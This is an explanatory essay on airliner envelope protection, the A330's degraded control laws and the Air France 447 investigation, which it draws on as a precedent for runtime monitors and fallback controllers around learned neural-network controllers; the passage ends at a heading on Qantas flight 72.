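# Aircraft envelope protection and degraded control laws as a precedent for learned controllers

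## How fly-by-wire aircraft enforce limits and what happens when their sensors fail

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speed, altitude, load and angle of attack within which it can fly safely. Envelope protection is the part of an airliner's flight-control software that keeps the aircraft from stalling, flying too fast, banking too steeply or overloading its structure, whatever the pilot does with the controls. Fly-by-wire makes this possible because computers receive electrical signals from the stick and use a rule called a control law to work out how far each surface on the wings and tail should move. In older aircraft, cables and rods run from the pilot's controls to the actuators that move these surfaces.

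Concorde was the first civil aircraft with electrical flight controls. Its analogue system copied the stick's movements onto the control surfaces. The Airbus A320, introduced in 1988, used digital computers to command every surface through far more complex control laws. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, reports that the A320 and its successors had logged more than 40 million flight hours by 2006. Boeing's 777 and 787 and Embraer's E-Jets now have envelope protection too.

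Envelope protection depends on sensor measurements, which can fail. When sensors or computers stop working, the aircraft loses its protections in steps, moving through degraded modes until the stick directly positions the control surfaces. Some designers of robots and aircraft controlled by trained neural networks have adopted a similar pattern, in which a monitor checks the network and switches to a simpler controller when it detects danger. Airliners have flown with their version for more than three decades, and accident investigators have examined in detail several cases where it went badly, so the aircraft record is worth studying closely before anyone relies on the newer designs.

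### Lift, stall and the measurement of airspeed

A wing's lift grows with the square of the airspeed and with a lift coefficient, which depends on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. French investigators set out the relation for level flight in the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), their bureau's study of the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330:

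m·g = K · Ps · Cl · M²

Here m·g is the aircraft's weight, K a constant for the aircraft, Ps the pressure of the surrounding air, Cl the lift coefficient and M the Mach number, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. An aircraft that slows from Mach 0.8 to Mach 0.7 at constant height needs about 31% more lift coefficient, which it gets by raising its angle of attack. The coefficient rises only up to a critical angle, beyond which it falls and the wing stalls. Pulling the nose up further then reduces lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

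Stall therefore depends on the angle of attack, but the A330's instruments did not show that angle to pilots, who judged their margin by airspeed. This margin is small at high altitude. According to the BEA, an A330 cruising at Mach 0.8 flies about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning, which corresponds to roughly 40 kt of airspeed.

Aircraft calculate airspeed from two pressures. A pitot probe, a tube facing into the airflow, measures total pressure, and flush sensors on the fuselage measure static pressure, the pressure of the undisturbed air. The faster the aircraft flies, the further total pressure rises above static. The A330 has three pitot probes and six static sensors, which feed three separate air data references (ADRs), the computers that turn pressures into speeds and altitudes. The captain's probes supply ADR 1, the first officer's supply ADR 2, and a standby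 set supplies ADR 3.

Each ADR computes the Mach number first, uses it to correct the static pressure for the position of the sensors, and derives airspeed and altitude from the result. It then uses the air temperature to calculate true airspeed, which an inertial unit uses to work out the wind. One false pressure reading can therefore make all of these values wrong. The BEA gives the example of an A330-200 flying at 35,000 ft and Mach 0.8 into a 30 kt headwind, whose probe ices up so that the computed Mach number drops to 0.3. Although the aircraft has not slowed, the indicated airspeed falls from 272 kt to 97 kt, the altitude reading drops by about 300 ft, and the computed wind changes from a 30 kt headwind to a 249 kt tailwind.

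Ice crystals can block a pitot probe without leaving anything on its outside. They bounce off the surface, but some enter the tube, and if they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can carry off the water, they pile up inside. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two, but until then the probe still supplies a pressure and the ADR still supplies a speed. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, distinguishes failures that leave a component dead from failures that leave it active but wrong, such as a radio altimeter that reads 500 ft when the aircraft is at 200 ft. A blocked pitot probe is the second kind of failure, so checking whether a signal is present won't detect it.

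### The control laws of the A330

The A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers, which apply one of several control laws depending on the failures they detect. The details below follow the BEA, except for some of the remaining protections, which come from *Flight Control Laws*, an article on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary.

| Law | Fore-and-aft stick commands | Sideways stick commands | What remains of the protections |
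|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | load factor | rate of roll | all: angle of attack, high speed, pitch attitude, bank angle, load factor |
| Alternate 1 | load factor | rate of roll | load factor and bank angle; a weaker resistance to low and high speeds |
| Alternate 2 | load factor | ailerons and spoilers directly | load factor; in some failures, the weaker resistance to low and high speeds |
| Alternate 2B | load factor, with some settings fixed for 330 kt | ailerons and spoilers directly | load factor only |
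| Direct | elevators directly | ailerons and spoilers directly | none |
| Abnormal attitudes | as alternate 2, without automatic trim | as alternate 2, with maximum authority | as alternate 2 |

With the stick at neutral in normal law, the computers hold a load factor (lift divided by weight) of 1 g and adjust the trim themselves, so the aircraft keeps its path even as its speed changes. The pitch and bank limits are well outside everyday flying. SKYbrary gives them as 30 degrees nose-up and 15 degrees nose-down for pitch, and 67 degrees for bank with the stick held fully over. Protection against a high angle of attack takes priority over all other protections. If a pilot holds the stick against its rear stop, the wing stays below its stall angle, and if the engines give too little thrust for level flight, the aircraft descends without stalling.

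In alternate law, the aircraft can stall because the limit on angle of attack is gone. The stick still commands load factor in pitch, so the aircraft feels much as before. SKYbrary describes a partial substitute in alternate 1, a nose-down demand at low speed that the computers derive from airspeed instead of angle of attack, but states that this is not automatic stall protection. The crew must rely on a stall warning, in which a synthetic voice calls "STALL, STALL", followed by a cricket sound and a light. The warning also depends on air data. Its threshold varies with Mach number, and if all three measured airspeeds fall below 60 kt, the system treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops. The designers reasoned that the vanes need enough airflow to measure angle of attack, and they wanted to prevent false alarms.

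In alternate law, pilots also lack a cue that they would feel through the stick in a conventional aircraft, where holding height as speed decays takes a steadily increasing pull. Under the A330's load-factor command it takes no pull, right up to the approach to stall. The BEA explains that certification authorities accepted this neutral behaviour because envelope protection made it tolerable. Alternate law keeps the behaviour but drops the protection. That seems a real weakness in the design, and the same problem can arise wherever regulators accept a feature because of a safeguard that can be lost while the feature remains.

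Alternate 2B applies when the computers have rejected all three ADRs. They can no longer calculate the limit speeds or show them to the crew, and without an airspeed to scale their pitch response, they use coefficients suited to 330 kt. The cockpit's warning display shows "PROT LOST" in every variety of alternate law, even though the load-factor limit survives in all of them. The pilots' only explicit sign of which variety they are in is a small red flag beside the speed scale.

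Direct law takes over after more serious failures, such as the loss of all three inertial reference units or all three primary computers. The pilot then trims by hand, and nothing limits the pilot's stick commands. The abnormal-attitudes law applies when the aircraft is far outside its envelope, for instance when it has rolled beyond 125 degrees. If all of these laws are lost, the crew can use a mechanical backup, through the tail trim and rudder pedals, to hold the aircraft roughly level while the computers restart.

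According to Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, the computers have full authority over the surfaces, so their control laws must use information on which at least two independent sources agree. Without that agreement, the computers revert to simpler laws in which surface movement is proportional to stick movement. An aircraft that kept enforcing a hard limit based on a false measurement could push its own nose down in safe flight, as has happened with faulty angle-of-attack data. Giving up the protection is less dangerous, provided that someone else can then keep the aircraft inside its envelope.

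### How the computers check airspeed

The whole ladder of control laws depends on detecting bad data. For airspeed, the A330's primary computers, as configured in 2009, used voting, which compares redundant sensors and discards the one that disagrees. The BEA describes the logic as follows.

- In normal operation the computers use the median of the three ADR speeds.
- If one speed deviates too far from the other two, they reject it and use the average of the remaining two.
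- If the difference between those two then becomes too great, they reject both and the control law changes to alternate 2.
- Separately, they watch the voted speed itself. If it falls by more than 30 kt in one second, the law changes to alternate 2.

In an invented example, the three ADRs read 272, 270 and 97 kt, so the computers discard 97 and use 271. If a second probe then ices over and its reading falls to 120 kt, the two remaining speeds differ by about 150 kt and the aircraft drops into alternate 2. If instead two probes ice over within the same second, the median itself falls towards 100 kt, which triggers the fourth rule because no airliner in cruise loses that much speed so quickly. Neither check establishes which reading is true, and neither would detect an error that grew slowly and equally in all three.

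Briere and colleagues describe a compromise in setting thresholds for the comparisons inside each flight computer, where a command channel calculates the surface movements and a separate monitoring channel checks them. The thresholds must be wide enough to prevent needless disconnections but tight enough that the aircraft can tolerate any error that goes undetected. Designers also require a discrepancy to persist for some time before the system acts on it. Sensor checks involve the same compromise, since a stricter monitor misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms.

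Two further computers handle automatic flight, and they need at least two valid ADRs and two valid inertial units. If fewer are valid, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnect, and the engines stay at their current setting. A single episode of bad air data can therefore remove both the autopilot and the envelope protection, so the crew must start flying by hand just when the aircraft has become easier to mishandle. When two speeds agree again, the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the pilots' displays, returns automatically, but the autopilot stays off until someone re-engages it.

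Voting protects against faults that strike one sensor at a time. It does much less against common-cause failures, in which several redundant parts fail at once for the same reason. Briere and colleagues describe how Airbus guarded the A320's flight computers against such failures. The aircraft has two types of computer, built by different design and manufacturing teams with different microprocessors and software. The computers sit in three separate locations, and their cables follow different routes. Traverse and colleagues report an A320 flight on which the air conditioning broke down and both computers of one type overheated and failed, because a batch contained a component with the wrong temperature range. On an A340 flight, an unusual fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In both cases the second type of computer remained available.

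That kind of diversity was much harder to achieve for the pitot probes. Each set had its own heating computer, so no single electrical fault could stop the heating of all three, but all three tubes were exposed to the same air. Certification rules required tests in supercooled water, at altitudes up to 30,000 ft and temperatures down to −40 °C. Airbus's own stricter specification from 1995 also covered ice crystals. Even so, the BEA notes that no wind tunnel can reproduce all the conditions a crew may meet, and that researchers did not yet know the exact composition of clouds above 30,000 ft. Between February 2005 and March 2009, operators of the A330 and the related A340 told Airbus of 16 incidents in cruise in which ice or water may have obstructed at least two probes.

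### Flying without an airspeed reading

The last layer of defence is a procedure that does not use the faulty airspeed measurement. At a given weight and altitude, each combination of pitch attitude and thrust settles the aircraft at a predictable speed, so a pilot can fly at a safe speed by setting the right pair of values. Pitch attitude comes from the inertial units, which sense rotation and acceleration and do not need air pressure. The crew can read thrust from the engine instruments.

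Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed begins when the crew notices that the speeds no longer make sense. If the safety of the flight is in question, the pilots immediately carry out a few actions from memory. They fly a set pitch attitude, 5 degrees nose-up at cruising altitude, with a set thrust. This steadies the aircraft and gives them time to open the handbook, which lists more exact values for level flight. They try to identify the faulty air data reference (ADR) only after this. The procedure also has them switch off the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic thrust, because two iced probes can agree on a wrong speed and the autopilot could then act on it.

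This fallback is well engineered because it is simple and doesn't depend on the part that has failed. Its weakness is that the crew must first recognise the situation and remember the list, and the crew of flight 447 never began it. Airbus made the memory items part of the procedure after the French authorities asked for changes between 1999 and 2001. In its safety analysis, Airbus then classed sudden inconsistent airspeeds as a "major" failure, two levels below catastrophic, on the grounds that crews were trained in the procedure. The safety case therefore depended on the pilots' performance, just as it would on the reliability of a valve or relay.

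### Limits a pilot can and cannot override

Manufacturers disagree about how firmly the computers should hold a limit while the sensors are working. Airbus builds hard limits, which pilots cannot override by applying more force to the stick. According to Evans (1999) in *Safety in Avionics*, Airbus says these limits let pilots get the maximum performance from the aircraft more consistently, with less risk of over-controlling it. Traverse and colleagues give the example of a pilot swerving to avoid another aircraft, who can concentrate on the flight path while the computers guard against stalling and overstressing the aircraft. Without the limits, the pilot would have to find the edge of the envelope by feel, and might stop short of it or go past it.

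Boeing's 777 has limits that a pilot can override. When the pilot rolls past a preset bank angle, an actuator makes the control wheel much heavier to turn, but a pilot who pushes harder than the actuator can still bank further. Bartley calls this "envelope protection" and uses "envelope limiting" for systems that prevent the pilot from exceeding the limit, whereas Airbus uses "protection" for its hard limits. Boeing chose this design partly so that the 777 would have conventional controls and behave as pilots would expect from their training and experience. It also wanted the crew to keep final authority, so they can feel from the heavier wheel that the aircraft is about to leave its normal envelope and decide whether to let it.

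In support of its approach, Airbus has reported that loss-of-control accidents are 89% lower for the latest generations of airliner, those with envelope protection. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of protection because newer airliners differ from older ones in other ways, including their displays, engines and crew training. It also does not help in choosing between hard and soft limits, because the recent airliners include Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft.

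The disagreement is mainly about how much to trust the measurements. If the angle-of-attack reading is right, a hard limit takes almost nothing away from the pilot and spares a frightened crew a delicate task. If the reading is wrong, a 777 pilot can still override the protection by applying more force to the controls, but an Airbus pilot has no direct way to override it. Airbus addresses this by removing the limit as soon as the computers detect the fault, which works as long as they detect it.

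Both manufacturers stop enforcing the flight envelope when their aircraft can no longer measure it. The 777's computers also take the middle of three values. If one source fails and the other two then disagree by a preset amount, the computers reject both. The 777 has normal, secondary and direct modes, and a total loss of air data puts it in secondary mode, where envelope protection is inactive. Bartley adds that the aircraft can fly for a long time in that condition, but an airline may not dispatch it that way.

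### Learned controllers and the Simplex architecture

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, usually of a neural network, instead of from hand-written rules. It can outperform hand-written control but is hard to certify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons to distrust such networks. A network may meet inputs unlike its training data, an attacker may craft small disturbances that mislead it, and its outputs may arrive late because the hardware and software that run it are designed for average speed rather than predictable timing. The paper treats the network as untrustworthy by definition and relies on the system around it for safety.

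That arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first devised to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical machinery and to upgrade control software while the plant was running. It has three components. A high-performance controller operates the system in ordinary conditions but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller is simple enough for engineers to analyse, and may only bring the machine to a halt. A runtime monitor checks the system's state and selects which controller is connected to the actuators. Such schemes are more broadly called runtime assurance, and the safe controller is called the fallback.

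The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still succeed. One method is to calculate the safe controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it is guaranteed to bring the system back to equilibrium. The network may keep control while the state is inside this region, and the monitor must switch before the state leaves it. Another method computes which states the system could reach from its current state and checks whether any are dangerous. For machines too complicated for either method, engineers set a cruder safety envelope, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance to obstacles. The monitor can return control to the network when conditions allow.

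The parts of the A330 correspond to this scheme fairly well.

| Role | Airbus A330 | System with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | normal law, usually with the autopilot engaged | neural network |
| Runtime monitor | the computers' checks on airspeed and other sensors | safety monitor that compares the measured state with a safe region |
| Fallback controller | alternate or direct law, with the pilots flying by hand | simple hand-written controller, halt procedure or human operator |
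| Sensors | pitot probes, static sensors, angle-of-attack vanes, inertial units | cameras, laser rangefinders, motion sensors |
| Last resort | set pitch and thrust, without airspeed | an emergency stop, where stopping is safe |

The A330's reversion from normal law differs from a Simplex system, in which engineers distrust the sophisticated controller and trust the fallback. Normal law is hand-written, and Airbus developed it under civil aviation's most stringent process. The aircraft leaves normal law because the sensor data have failed, and the law it falls back to offers less protection. Envelope protection within normal law is a closer parallel to Simplex, because the pilot acts as the powerful but fallible controller and the protection intervenes near the edge of the envelope. An Airbus therefore has two supervisors. Envelope protection uses sensor data to override the pilot, and a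 second supervisor disables that protection when the sensors disagree.

In these terms, the A330's designers faced a problem that the basic Simplex scheme leaves aside. Let x be the true state of the machine, x̂ the state its sensors report, and R the region from which the fallback can recover. The monitor should test whether x is in R, but it can only test whether x̂ is. Depending on the direction of the sensor error, it can either take control from a network that was doing well or leave the network in charge until recovery is impossible. A monitor that detects disagreement among the sensors can hand over at once, but the fallback may need the same sensors.

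The danger is greater for a learned controller because the unfamiliar conditions that take a network beyond its training can also corrupt the measurements. Heavy snow, for example, may cause errors in a vehicle's neural network and also block the rangefinder that its monitor relies on. This would be a common-cause failure of the controller and the monitor meant to catch its errors, much as ice crystals can block three pitot probes together. This leaves open what a monitor can still decide when its own measurements are wrong, and what a fallback must be able to do without.

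## The Air France 447 investigation

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The probes cleared within about a minute, but less than four and a half minutes after the first false speed reading, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the BEA, the engines and control surfaces responded correctly to the crew until the end. Its investigators had to explain how a brief loss of airspeed data led to the crash of an aircraft that was otherwise largely sound.

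Search teams recovered both flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres 23 months after the accident. The recorders gave investigators unusually good evidence, including about 1,300 parameters and two hours of cockpit sound. However, they did not store the speed on the right-hand pilot's display or the position of the guidance bars. The BEA reconstructed these using fault messages stored in the automatic-flight computers and calculations of what the displays would have shown. For some moments, investigators therefore know only approximately what the pilot at the controls saw.

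### The first fifteen seconds

The captain left for a rest at about 2:02 UTC, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit while the autopilot flew the aircraft at 35,000 ft through the belt of storms near the equator. The co-pilot in the right seat, who was responsible for the controls, had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft, and the one in the left seat had 6,547. They turned 12 degrees left after studying the weather radar, slowed towards Mach 0.80 and switched on engine de-icing. They discussed turbulence and whether to climb, but not the possibility of losing their speed readings.

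The speed from the first officer's probe began to fall at 2:10:03.5 at the earliest. About half a second later, the captain's probe also gave a falsely low speed, for less than a second. With two of the three speeds low, the value used by the flight-control computers fell sharply. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected and the control law changed from normal to alternate 2B, which keeps only the load-factor limit. The standby probe failed from 2:10:07 to 2:10:10 and again from 2:10:14. When it failed, the crew also lost automatic thrust and the flight director's guidance bars. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 kt to 60 kt.

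Of these events, the pilots noticed the autopilot alarm, which was by far the loudest. At the same moment, a gust rolled the aircraft 8.4 degrees to the right in two seconds. The co-pilot in the right seat said "I have the controls" and moved the stick left and back. He then fought the roll with rapid movements, roughly from stop to stop. In alternate 2 law, the stick moves the ailerons directly. He was getting used to that response in turbulence, at an altitude where pilots almost never fly by hand.

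While doing so, he raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The BEA found the initial pull fairly easy to understand. The blocked probe had also made his altimeter suddenly read about 330 ft too low and his display show a descent of about 600 ft per minute, so he may have been trying to return to a height he had never left. The investigators could not explain why he kept pulling. The possibilities they list include his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, his focus on the roll, and mental overload that kept him from flying accurately.

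### From the climb to the sea

At 2:10:16 the left-seat pilot said "we've lost the speeds". He then read out messages from the warning display, in a disorganised order, while the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 ft per minute. An airliner at that height has nowhere near the thrust for such a climb, so it paid with speed. A rough sum shows the price. At Mach 0.8 and 35,000 ft, the true airspeed is about 461 kt. Climbing 3,000 ft purely by trading speed for height, with no drag, gives

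v² = v₀² − 2gh,

which leaves about 380 kt. Since lift grows with the square of the speed, the wing then needs nearly half as much lift coefficient again to support the same weight, before any allowance for the thinner air.

The left-seat pilot saw the climb at about 2:10:27 and told his colleague several times to go back down. The BEA calls his instructions imprecise but sufficient for the short term. The nose came down, though not far enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display became correct again, reading 223 kt. By 2:10:49 the pitch attitude was a little above 6 degrees, the roll was under control and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees.

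At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The right-seat pilot set maximum thrust and pulled the nose up again. Two seconds later the airframe started to shake, and by about 2:10:57 the shaking, which pilots call buffet, had probably reached the level that test pilots consider a deterrent to going any further. The aircraft, now stalled, peaked at about 38,000 ft with pitch attitude and angle of attack both at 16 degrees. At about that time the right-hand display recovered, and the crew had good measurements again, with all three airspeeds in agreement for the first time in a minute, at 185 kt.

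When the captain came back at 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling through 35,000 ft at about 10,000 ft per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The pilots told him they had lost control and tried everything. None of the three mentioned a stall. The nose stayed well above the horizon for most of the descent, and every later valid reading of the angle of attack was at least 35 degrees. The BEA judged that by then only a very purposeful crew that understood its situation might have recovered. The recording ends at 2:14:28.

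### The computers detected the fault but did not name it

Within about a second and a half of the first false reading, the computers, which were the first detector in this chain, had rejected the airspeed data and withdrawn the protections that depended on it. To check how the computers behaved for the rest of the flight, the BEA recalculated the elevator and horizontal tail movements from the pilots' inputs, and the results matched the recordings.

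The BEA found that several aircraft systems had identified the origin of the problem, but each generated messages only about its own lost functions. The display correctly showed that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off and that the aircraft was in alternate law with protections lost, but no line mentioned airspeed measurements. The list also shifted while the left-seat pilot was reading it, as new messages of higher priority arrived. The only line about speed gave a maximum, 330 kt or Mach 0.82, and no minimum. A pilot without a trustworthy speed reading could conclude from this that flying too fast was the main danger, and the natural response to that is to raise the nose.

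Both co-pilots said within about ten seconds that the speeds were wrong, but they never called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which would have had them set 5 degrees of pitch and a fixed thrust. The BEA offers several reasons. The crew had practised the exercise in a simulator some months earlier, but that scenario produced no warning messages, whereas the real event produced many. Air France had divided Airbus's procedure into an emergency manoeuvre, for use when the flight was "dangerously affected", and a longer checklist for other cases. Pilots had trained for the manoeuvre at low altitude and tended to associate it with the danger of hitting the ground. A crew that did not think it was in that kind of danger would use the checklist, which in such a case did not remind them to switch off the automatic systems.

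The left-seat pilot had not diagnosed the problem, and his attempt to help made it slightly worse. He switched his colleague's display to the standby source just before the first officer's probe recovered. As a result, the right-hand display showed a false speed for up to 61 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on the left display and 54 on the standby instrument.

Alternate law still trims the aircraft automatically, so the pilot flying also did not have to pull harder on the stick as the speed fell, and he lacked that cue to the loss of speed. After the stall warning began, the horizontal tail moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there until impact. The BEA thinks the missing cue could have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognise the approaching stall.

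The abnormal-attitudes law, which works without automatic trim, might also have intervened. It can normally engage on several criteria, but the computers had rejected all the air data, including the angle of attack, so only the criteria based on the inertial units remained. The aircraft was falling at an angle of attack of 40 degrees, but its nose was only about 15 degrees up and its wings were within 40 degrees of level, so it never met those criteria.

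The same dependence ran through most of what the crew could see, hear or feel.

| Cue | What it relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | pitot probes | false for 29 to 61 seconds, depending on the display |
| Altitude and vertical speed | static pressure, corrected using the Mach number | a false drop of about 330 ft and a false descent |
| Speed-trend arrow | recent changes in measured airspeed | pointed to acceleration around the time of the stall warning |
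| Stall-speed marker on the speed scale | air data accepted by the flight-control computers | disappeared |
| Stall warning | angle-of-attack vanes, with a threshold and validity check based on air data | cut short at first, later switched on and off |
| Flight-director bars | at least two air data computers in agreement | vanished and returned, sometimes calling for a climb |
| Buffet | the airframe itself | genuine, but the pilot may have taken it for overspeed |
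| Pitch attitude and engine thrust | inertial units and engine sensors | available throughout |

The speed-trend arrow predicts the speed ten seconds ahead from recent changes. When the first officer's probe cleared, its reading jumped from a false low value to the true one, and the arrow wrongly indicated acceleration. The pilot flying later said "I have the impression we have speed", pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The BEA considers it possible that he mistakenly believed the aircraft was in overspeed. Training documents had also taught crews that buffet could mean either a stall or excessive speed, although an A330 experiences buffet only near the stall.

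### How the stall warning failed twice

The stall warning sounded three times in the minute after the autopilot disconnected. The angle-of-attack vanes that feed it were not iced, and the angle of attack was above the proper threshold each time. The warning still misled the crew, because two parts of its logic also used data from the blocked probes.

The stall warning threshold falls as the Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a lower angle of attack at high Mach numbers. It is constant up to about Mach 0.3, declines almost linearly to about Mach 0.75, and then drops more steeply to Mach 0.82. The computers use the highest valid value of the three Mach numbers, so one working probe is enough to keep the warning sensitive, but this doesn't help when all three values are too low.

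The stall warning sounded seconds after the autopilot disconnected, from 2:10:10.4 to 2:10:11.3 and again from 2:10:13 to 2:10:13.4. The BEA calculated the true Mach number from ground speed, wind and temperature, and found that the second warning should have continued until about 2:10:15.5 and then sounded again from 2:10:17 to 2:10:19. It stopped early because the three false Mach numbers had raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, far above the actual angle of attack. The crew heard only two brief warnings, and the other pilot asked, "What is that?" The right-seat pilot was still pulling back when the warnings stopped.

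The BEA thinks that earlier stall warnings, which stopped by themselves within a second and so looked like false alarms, may have undermined the crew's trust in the one that began at 2:10:51. That warning was correct, used a good threshold and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. However, no display confirmed it because the stall speed marker had disappeared, and the altitude alert, a repeating chord, had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. Research cited by the investigators suggests that people under heavy load tend to favour what they see when it conflicts with what they hear. The pilot flying may also have held the common belief that an Airbus cannot stall, which is true only in normal law.

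The other faulty part was the validity check, which rejects the vane readings and silences the warning when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 kt. In the deep stall, air struck the aircraft from far below the nose, so the forward-pointing probes registered very little of it and the measured speeds dropped below 60 kt. The aircraft was actually moving much faster. Its last recorded ground speed was 107 kt and its last recorded descent rate was 10,912 ft per minute, or about 108 kt, which combine to roughly 150 kt, ignoring wind. That was enough airflow for the vanes to work, but the computers rejected their usable readings because the airspeed measurements were poor.

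So the warning stopped at about 2:11:45, while the captain was assessing the situation, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees. From then on it behaved in the opposite way to what a pilot needs. Lowering the nose reduced the angle of attack, which raised the measured speed above 60 kt. This made the vane readings valid and set off the warning. Raising the nose stopped it. The warning sounded ten more times before impact. According to the BEA, the pilot flying responded at least twice by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

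The on-and-off stall alarm probably affected the outcome less than its strangeness suggests. The BEA says it was doubtless already too late to regain control when the alarm became intermittent, and the crew had not recovered during the previous 54 seconds, when it sounded continuously. The intermittent alarm may well have prevented the captain from understanding the situation, since he arrived just as the continuous alarm stopped and had not seen how the descent started. To the extent that the shortened alarms at 2:10:10 and 2:10:13 led the crew to disbelieve the later one, they mattered more to the outcome, but no recording can establish what the pilots concluded from them.

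### The guidance bars that came back

The flight director shows two green bars, one for pitch and one for roll, in the middle of each pilot's main display, and pilots steer to centre them. Unlike the autopilot, the bars reappear automatically once the air data sources have agreed again for about a second.

The crew of flight 447 did not switch off the flight director, although the procedure for unreliable airspeed requires it. The bars vanished at 2:10:08 and came back at 2:10:17 for four seconds, still set to hold the cruising altitude. By then the aircraft was climbing. When they next returned, at 2:10:26, they were in a mode that holds a vertical speed, with a target climb rate of 6,000 ft per minute, which matched the aircraft's own at that moment. From 2:10:42 the target was a climb of 1,400 ft per minute. After one more brief gap, the bars stayed on the displays from 2:10:47 until 2:11:40,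 through the stall warning, the top of the climb and the beginning of the fall.

A small line of text at the top of the display showed the flight director's change of mode, but neither pilot read it out. In the BEA's reconstruction, the pilot flying kept the nose close to the flight director's pitch bar, on average slightly above it. At one stage the bar could have led him to a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, the same pitch given in the stall procedure for take-off. He may have believed he was holding his cruising level. The investigators consider it likely that the bars influenced him, but cannot be sure that he followed them.

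The flight director bars seemed more credible when they returned, because they disappeared when the data were bad. Their return showed only that two sources agreed again. The logic did not check whether the aircraft was still doing what the crew had last chosen, or whether a stall warning was sounding. The control law stayed in alternate 2B for the rest of the flight, even after all three speeds agreed, so the crew got back guidance that assumed a healthy aircraft without the protection that would have made it safe to follow.

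### What the aircraft would have done by itself

The BEA also simulated the aircraft's movements from 2:10:00 to 2:10:54, using the manufacturer's theoretical model and the recorded stick and thrust inputs. The engineers added a 15 kt headwind to match the recorded ground speed, and gusts to reproduce the turbulence. They ended the simulation at 2:10:54 because the model is valid only inside the envelope covered by flight tests. In the simulation, the gust caused the first roll, and the pilot's inputs caused the rolling that followed. His inputs also caused the climb, apart from small variations caused by the air.

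They then removed the pilot's inputs. The aircraft gradually rolled further to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. During the minute of false speed readings, an A330 in alternate law therefore needed only a small roll correction and almost no pitch input. The control law was an adequate fallback for this emergency, but the pilots, who were the other part of the fallback, flew the aircraft out of its envelope.

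This result would not justify a procedure that tells crews to leave the controls alone. The automatic thrust had been slowing the aircraft when it disconnected, and the system then locked the engines at about 84% of their reference fan speed, while level flight needed 95%. The BEA notes that an A330 in alternate law with too little thrust would eventually stall even if nobody touched the stick, because the law holds the aircraft's path as its speed decays. The crew had to restore thrust at some point, but they had more time than they knew because they could do so without knowing the airspeed.

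### "Common failure mode"

Before the accident, Airbus and the regulators expected pilots who lost all airspeed readings to steady the aircraft by basic flying skill, then identify the fault, then apply the right procedure. In theory these steps were successive defences, so a good diagnosis could still make up for a clumsy first response.

The BEA concluded that the crew's initial control of the aircraft and their diagnosis of the problem were not independent. A surprise strong enough to spoil the initial handling can also destroy the understanding needed for diagnosis. On flight 447, the climb set off new alarms that made diagnosis harder, and without a diagnosis nobody corrected the climb. The BEA describes the safety model as being in "common failure mode" when the supposed capacity for first control and then diagnosis is lost. The term comes from the engineering of redundant equipment.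 The three pitot probes had failed in the same way, because all of them were in one cloud of ice crystals, and the crew was supposed to compensate for that failure.

The airspeed failure was classified as "major" based on assumptions about how the crew would respond, and the investigators found that those assumptions did not hold in the accident.

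## Investigations of protections that acted on false data or were silently missing

On flight 447, the computers detected within seconds that their airspeed data were bad and withdrew the protections that depended on them. Fault checks can also miss bad data. An envelope protection that receives a false angle of attack may push the nose down in response to a stall that isn't happening. If the false reading is stuck at a normal value, the protection stays nominally active but never acts. Investigators have documented both errors on Airbus aircraft. A related error, in which a single sensor drove the controls, brought down two Boeing 737 MAXs.

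All these cases concern angle of attack. Vanes on the sides of the nose measure it by lining up with the airflow. On an Airbus, each of the three vanes feeds its own air data reference (ADR).

### How the A330 combined its three vanes

The A330's primary computers use the median of three readings for airspeed, but they could not do this for angle of attack because vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage and vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two right-hand vanes can be wrong by a similar amount, and the median would then exclude the better reading. The computers instead used the average of vanes 1 and 2, one from each side, and used vane 3 only for checking.

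The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report on the Qantas accident described below, gives the details. The computers compared the three readings 25 times a second, using the following rules.

- If any reading differed from the median by more than a set threshold for over one second, the computers rejected its ADR for the rest of the flight. They did not tell the crew.
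- As soon as vane 1 or vane 2 crossed the threshold, the computers stopped using current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- When the 1.2 seconds ran out, they took one fresh average of vanes 1 and 2. They did not compare this sample with vane 3 or limit how far it could jump.
- After that sample, they returned to normal working, in which a rate limit allowed the value to change only gradually.

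These rules dealt well with the faults engineers usually expect. If a vane jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, the computers rejected it after one second, before the held value expired, and then used the other two vanes. A single short spike was over by the time the held value expired. The rules failed when one spike started the 1.2-second hold and a second spike from the same vane happened to be present when the hold ended.

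### Qantas flight 72

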